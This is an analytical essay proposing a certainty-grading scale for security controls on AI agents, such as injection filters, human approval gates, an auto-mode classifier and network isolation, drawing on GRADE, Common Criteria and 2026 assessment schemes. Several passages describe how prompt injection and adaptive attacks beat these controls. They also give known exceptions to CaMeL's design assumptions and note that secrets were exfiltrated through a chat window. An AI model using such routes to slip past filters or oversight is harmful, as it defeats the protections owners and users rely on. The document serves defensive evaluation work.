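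Some schemes from 2026 are closer to what the owner of an agent needs. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rates 40 capabilities of a released agent, such as protecting secrets and controlling consequential actions, on a scale from 0 to 3. It separately records the strength of the evidence, from documentation up to independent testing. An agent earns between 0 and 7 stripes overall, but no more than two unless someone has demonstrated its safety behaviours in actual runs. The ratings measure how well developers have built each capability, not how much harm it prevents.

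*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a four-level assurance scale for controls and a separate scale for how independent the evidence is. The method credits a control only if someone has shown that it works under realistic failure. Each piece of evidence applies to an exact configuration and has an expiry date. The paper also relates the method to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy. A safety case helps readers find the assumptions its conclusion depends on, even without a grade.

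*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of confidence in an audit of a leading AI company. The lowest relies on a few weeks of testing, in which auditors take most of the company's statements at face value, and the highest relies on continuous checks designed to catch deliberate deception. Nobody has yet shown that any of these 2026 schemes leads to better decisions. Srivastava states that the new parts of R-BED have not been empirically validated, and Naik and colleagues have not yet calibrated their settings.

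### Why effect and certainty need separate figures

Suppose one vendor reports that its filter stops 90% of a fixed set of attacks that the vendor chose. Independent testers find that another vendor's filter stops 40% of attacks by an adaptive attacker. A single score might rate the two filters equally, and a buyer who compared only the percentages would choose the first.

The buyer could instead estimate how likely each result is to hold in use:

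expected reduction = (chance the result holds × measured reduction) + (chance it doesn't × reduction in that case)

Assume that either filter stops only 10% of attacks if its result doesn't hold. If the 90% result has a 30% chance of holding and the 40% result has a 90% chance, the expected reductions are 34% and 37%, so weak evidence can cancel out an apparently large advantage. These chances are invented, and the buyer would have to estimate the real ones. The buyer needs to know both the size of the effect and how certain it is, because a small effect is a reason to look for another control, while low certainty is a reason to run another test.

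Neither figure means much without the threat, the configuration and the date. The record for the filter in the earlier example might specify a stranger who sends one fixed attack by email, a particular version of the filter and of the assistant's model, and a test in November 2026. The effect would be a 75% relative reduction (53% to 87%) with 1% of honest mail blocked. If the owner later learned that the stranger could send 25 messages, this record wouldn't cover that threat, and the owner would need a new record.

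### A worked scale

The scale below is a proposal that combines ideas from these schemes, and nobody has validated it. The grade describes only the certainty of the evidence.

| Grade | What someone has established | Example for the email filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Named only | A catalogue or vendor recommends the control | A catalogue lists filtering beside prompt injection |
| 1: Present and configured | The control is on wherever it should be | An inspector finds it on for personal and shared mailboxes |
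| 2: Operates as specified | The control does what its description promises | It blocks messages that contain the listed phrases |
| 3: Measured with fixed attacks | An on/off comparison shows how much it reduces a static attack set | Thefts fall from 40 in 100 attempts to 10 in 100 |
| 4: Measured with adaptive attacks | Independent testers confirm the effect with adaptive attacks and held-out cases, and report utility | An outside team tailors new attacks to the filter and counts the honest mail it blocks |
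| 5: Supported in deployment | A fair comparison in real use agrees with the tests | Canary attacks succeed less often for users chosen at random to get the filter first |

At grades 0 to 2, the owner should record the control's effect as unmeasured, no matter how impressive the vendor's description is. The scale separates fixed from adaptive attacks because defences that stopped nearly all fixed attacks often failed against adaptive ones.

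A test may meet only some of the conditions for grade 4. For example, an outside team might use adaptive attacks but never check whether the filter blocks legitimate mail. A filter that blocked all mail would do very well in such a test, so the result stays at grade 3, with a note that this check is missing.

Showing that a control fails takes less evidence than showing that it works, because held-out cases and utility figures guard against making a control look better than it is. If adaptive attackers get past an email filter nearly every time, the filter does little to stop them, however much legitimate mail it blocks. Such a result can receive grade 4 without a utility figure.

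Grade 5 requires a comparison group, so a log of blocked attacks doesn't qualify, however long it is.

### Protection by design

For some controls, such as removing the assistant's sending tool, confidence comes from an argument about the design rather than from trial attacks. That argument depends on its assumptions, so an owner should grade it by listing and checking each one.

CaMeL, which has the model write a program before reading any untrusted data, is harder to grade because each of its main assumptions has a known exception.

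| Assumption | Exception |
|---|---|
| The user's request contains no text from an attacker | The user pastes a stranger's email into the request |
| The program allows only the steps the task needs | The user tells the agent to follow the instructions in a file |
| The interpreter labels all data correctly | A program leaks a bank balance by leaving a variable unchanged |
| Agents treat one another's messages as untrusted | A coordinating agent puts a summary of untrusted data into a request |

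An owner can grade each assumption as assumed, inspected, or tested by someone who tried to break it. The whole argument gets the lowest grade among its assumptions, because an attacker needs only one of them to be false. Even if an owner is 95% sure of each of four assumptions, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%.

Formal proof is strongest for small mechanisms. A check against a list of recipients is small enough to analyse completely, but an interpreter that tracks data through arbitrary programs is much harder. According to Common Criteria, level 7, which requires formal methods, is practical only for products with "tightly focused security functionality". Evaluators at that level still test the product and look for vulnerabilities.

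Even a sound argument that a control blocks one route of attack has to be combined with a measurement of how often attackers use that route. If 30% of thefts use the sending tool, removing it prevents at most 30% of thefts, and fewer if attackers find another route.

### Reasons to lower a grade

Each of the five problems for which assessors using GRADE lower a rating has an equivalent in tests of agents.

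| Problem in medicine | Equivalent for a control on an agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imprecision | Few cases | Only one of 43 attacks in Shaw's test succeeded with no control, so the test couldn't show whether a restriction helped |
| Indirectness | A different threat, or an outdated version | Trajectory Labs tested new Claude models with attacks optimised against an older one |
| Publication bias | Selective reporting | A vendor publishes its best result out of twenty |
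| Risk of bias | A tester with a stake in the result, or faulty scoring | Anthropic's study of human approval supports a default in its own product |
| Inconsistency | Tests that disagree for no known reason | Different teams found very different losses of utility with CaMeL |

Each problem lowers the grade by one level, or by two if it is severe. The deductions apply only to evidence about the effect, so they can't take a control below grade 2 if someone has confirmed that it operates. If a control falls from grade 3 to grade 2, its owner should treat the measured effect as a rough indication and not rely on it.

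Whether a test has too few cases depends on the decision. In the earlier worked example, the filter would pay for itself if a theft cost more than about $1,100, but because of the uncertainty in the test, this threshold could be anywhere from $800 to $1,800. If a theft costs $5,000, the filter is worthwhile across that whole range, so the grade needs no deduction. If a theft costs $1,000, the same test can't show whether the filter is worthwhile, so the grade should fall.

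Selective reporting can make a useless control look good. If a vendor tests a useless filter on 20 independent benchmarks, each with a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one favourable result to advertise. Publishing the test plan in advance would let buyers ask about any results the vendor left out.

Assessors should use the deductions sparingly. GRADE's handbook advises them to lower a rating for bias only if they are confident that the risk is substantial. When several problems are borderline, it suggests deducting for one or two of them and explaining the choice in a footnote.

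Medicine's practice of raising a rating when an effect is very large doesn't carry over well to tests of AI agents. Assessors using GRADE may do this partly because hidden differences between patients are unlikely to explain all of a very large effect. In a test of an agent, the tester can keep everything except the control the same, so hidden differences are a smaller worry than attacks that are too weak. A very large effect against fixed attacks does little to show that the control would stop stronger ones. MetaSecAlign, for example, resisted nearly all fixed attacks but almost no adaptive ones.

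### When a grade expires

A grade also becomes less reliable over time. Brundage and colleagues warn that audit results can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to expire automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. According to *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026), current standards contain comparatively little explicit material on how long evidence stays valid.

Cancelling every result after every update would be wasteful. Srivastava suggests recording which parts of a system each piece of evidence depends on, so that a change invalidates only the evidence that depends on the changed part. The rules for two of the email assistant's controls might be as follows.

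| Change | Filter | List of allowed recipients |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the filter's model | Falls to grade 2 after a check that it operates | No change |
| The vendor replaces the assistant's model | Falls one level | No change to the argument that unlisted addresses are blocked |
| The owner connects a calendar | No grade for attacks by invitation until someone tests them | Still covers theft by email, but not by invitation |
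| Six months pass without a new test | Falls to grade 2 | The owner checks that the list is still active |

The six-month limit is arbitrary, but controls that rely on judgment need some limit, because attackers improve even when the product stays the same. For example, CAISI's new attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded far more often than older attacks on the same model. A rule enforced by software, such as a list of allowed addresses, needs less frequent testing because cleverer wording doesn't get an unlisted address accepted.

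Evidence that a control fails stays valid longer than evidence that it works. If attackers could beat a filter in 2025, better attacks in 2026 won't make that result obsolete, although a better model or filter might.

When a grade lapses, the owner can restore grade 3 with little work by rerunning the fixed attacks from the earlier test, but restoring grade 4 requires attackers to adapt their attacks to the new version.

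### Four controls on the scale

The effect in each row below is the share of dangerous actions or successful attacks that the control stopped. A control can have more than one row because its grade depends on the threat.

| Control | Threat and test | Effect | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt marking (Spotlighting) | Adaptive injections against AgentDojo agents, published October 2025 | At most 5% | Grade 4 |
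| Human approval of each action | One clearly dangerous command in a Claude Code session, 2026 | 14% (12% to 16%) | Grade 2 |
| Auto mode classifier | Tool calls that attackers need in AgentDojo, September 2026 | 87% (84% to 90%), with 1% to 3% of legitimate calls refused | Grade 3 |
| Auto mode classifier | Actions outside an unclear request, November 2026 | 46% (28% to 65%), with 37% of authorised actions blocked | Grade 2 |
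| Network isolation | Attacks in two tasks on six coding harnesses, October 2026 | 98.5%, with utility down 24.5 points | Grade 2 from tests, plus a strong argument from design |

Prompt marking has the highest certainty grade in the table and the smallest effect. More than 95% of the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded, which limits the effect to 5% even without a matching run. The grade applies to the agents in that test. An owner with a late-2026 model should lower it to grade 3, since newer models may follow the markers more reliably. The markers might also stop many careless attackers, but that threat would need its own row.

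**Human approval.** Every dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment would have run without an approval gate, so the share that people refused, a seventh, measures the gate's effect directly. The result starts at grade 3 because the commands were fixed in advance. It falls to 2 because Anthropic sells the alternative to human approval and hasn't reported how many different commands it used. In the best result for better approval prompts, people refused 76% of unsafe requests. That result also falls to grade 2, because half of the requests in the test were malicious and each person saw only twelve requests. The owner therefore can't tell whether a gate would stop a seventh of dangerous actions or three-quarters of them.

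**The auto mode classifier.** Sharma and colleagues' result for calls that attackers need keeps its grade of 3 because it comes from an outside team, covers 581 attacks and counts refusals of legitimate work. It would need to include adaptive attacks to reach grade 4. The result for unclear requests falls to grade 2 because it covers only 24 out-of-scope actions. Auto mode needs separate grades because the two threats are very different, and an average would be wrong for both.

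**Network isolation** drops from grade 3 to grade 2 because its measured effects, though unusually large, come from only two tasks. How the control works supports the result much better than more runs of those tasks would. If the operating system blocks every outgoing connection, an attack that needs one will fail however it is worded. The owner has to confirm that isolation is on, that it covers every program the agent can start, and that private data has no other way out. The last point needs the closest check, because NVIDIA's testers got secrets out through the chat window.

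Sorting this table by certainty or effect alone could lead a buyer to a poor choice. Prompt marking ranks highest for certainty but is clearly the worst control in the table against a determined attacker. Network isolation ranks highest for effect, but it would make an agent useless if its job was to install software.

### Objections to grading

**A single grade doesn't show which attackers the assessment considered.** Some existing security certificates have this problem. *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, guidance from Sweden's defence procurement agency (FMV), explains that one common type of Common Criteria assessment covers only attackers with basic potential. Evaluators needn't report weaknesses that take a moderately capable attacker to exploit. A buyer who sees the certificate but doesn't know about this limit could easily trust the product too much.

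Buyers can also read too much into a component's certification. Common Criteria warns that using a certified component inside another product gives no formal assurance about how the two interact. The same is true of controls on an agent, so a filter and a classifier that are each graded 4 still need to be tested together.

The remedy is to give each threat its own row and never publish an average. This won't fully solve the problem, because people comparing many products will still quote the grade alone. But without grades, they would probably quote the vendor's attack success rate, which leaves out even more.

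**Vendors will game the grades.** AgentStripes supports this worry. When language-model judges assessed the same evidence again, 27 of 30 agents got the same result. When Naik and colleagues changed which evidence the judges saw, only 11 of 22 agents got the same result. A vendor that chooses the evidence can therefore influence its own grade, even if the judges are consistent. A vendor could also hire a weak attacker, call the test adaptive and claim grade 4.

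Several rules would make the grades harder to game. The record should include the attacker's budget and skill, not just the word "adaptive". Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors define their own measures, disclose financial ties and work under standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. Missing evidence should count as missing, not as a pass, as in AgentStripes, where 12 of the 30 agents received no level because the judges hadn't seen the necessary files.

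Honest assessors would still sometimes disagree. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* notes that two people can reasonably reach different conclusions from the same evidence. The GRADE handbook describes the method's main benefit as making judgments explicit, so that readers can see why assessors lowered a rating and can disagree with them.

**An adaptive test could cost too much for one customer, but a vendor could spread the cost over many.** Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that their most basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and the next level $1 million or more. Testing one filter should cost much less than auditing a company's AI system, but it could still be too expensive for a single customer. At $500 per theft, the filter in the worked example prevents only $150,000 of theft a year. If the vendor paid $300,000 for a test and shared the result with 1,000 customers,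 the cost would be $300 per customer.

Sharing works only if customers use similar configurations, which is another reason for vendors to ship controls with safe defaults. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many agent security issues have no standard benchmark or adversarial testing method, so each team has to build its own. For some low-risk agents, grade 3 may be the highest grade worth paying for.

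**A control can be worth using at grade 1 if it is cheap, easy to reverse and unlikely to do harm.** If owners treated a low grade as a ban, useful controls could go unused while people gathered evidence, which would be a serious problem. The owner of the email assistant could instead switch on an untested filter today, check that legitimate mail still arrives, and collect better evidence while the filter runs.

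Owners need more confidence in a control when they use it to justify taking another risk. Suppose there are 400 thefts a year without a filter, and the filter has a 30% chance of stopping 90% of them and a 70% chance of stopping only 10%. Adding it lowers the expected number of thefts to 264. But if the owner trusts the filter enough to remove other restrictions, and this doubles the number of attacks that would succeed without the filter, the expected number rises to 528. At this grade of confidence, the filter is worth adding, but it doesn't justify removing the approval gate or connecting the assistant to more private data.
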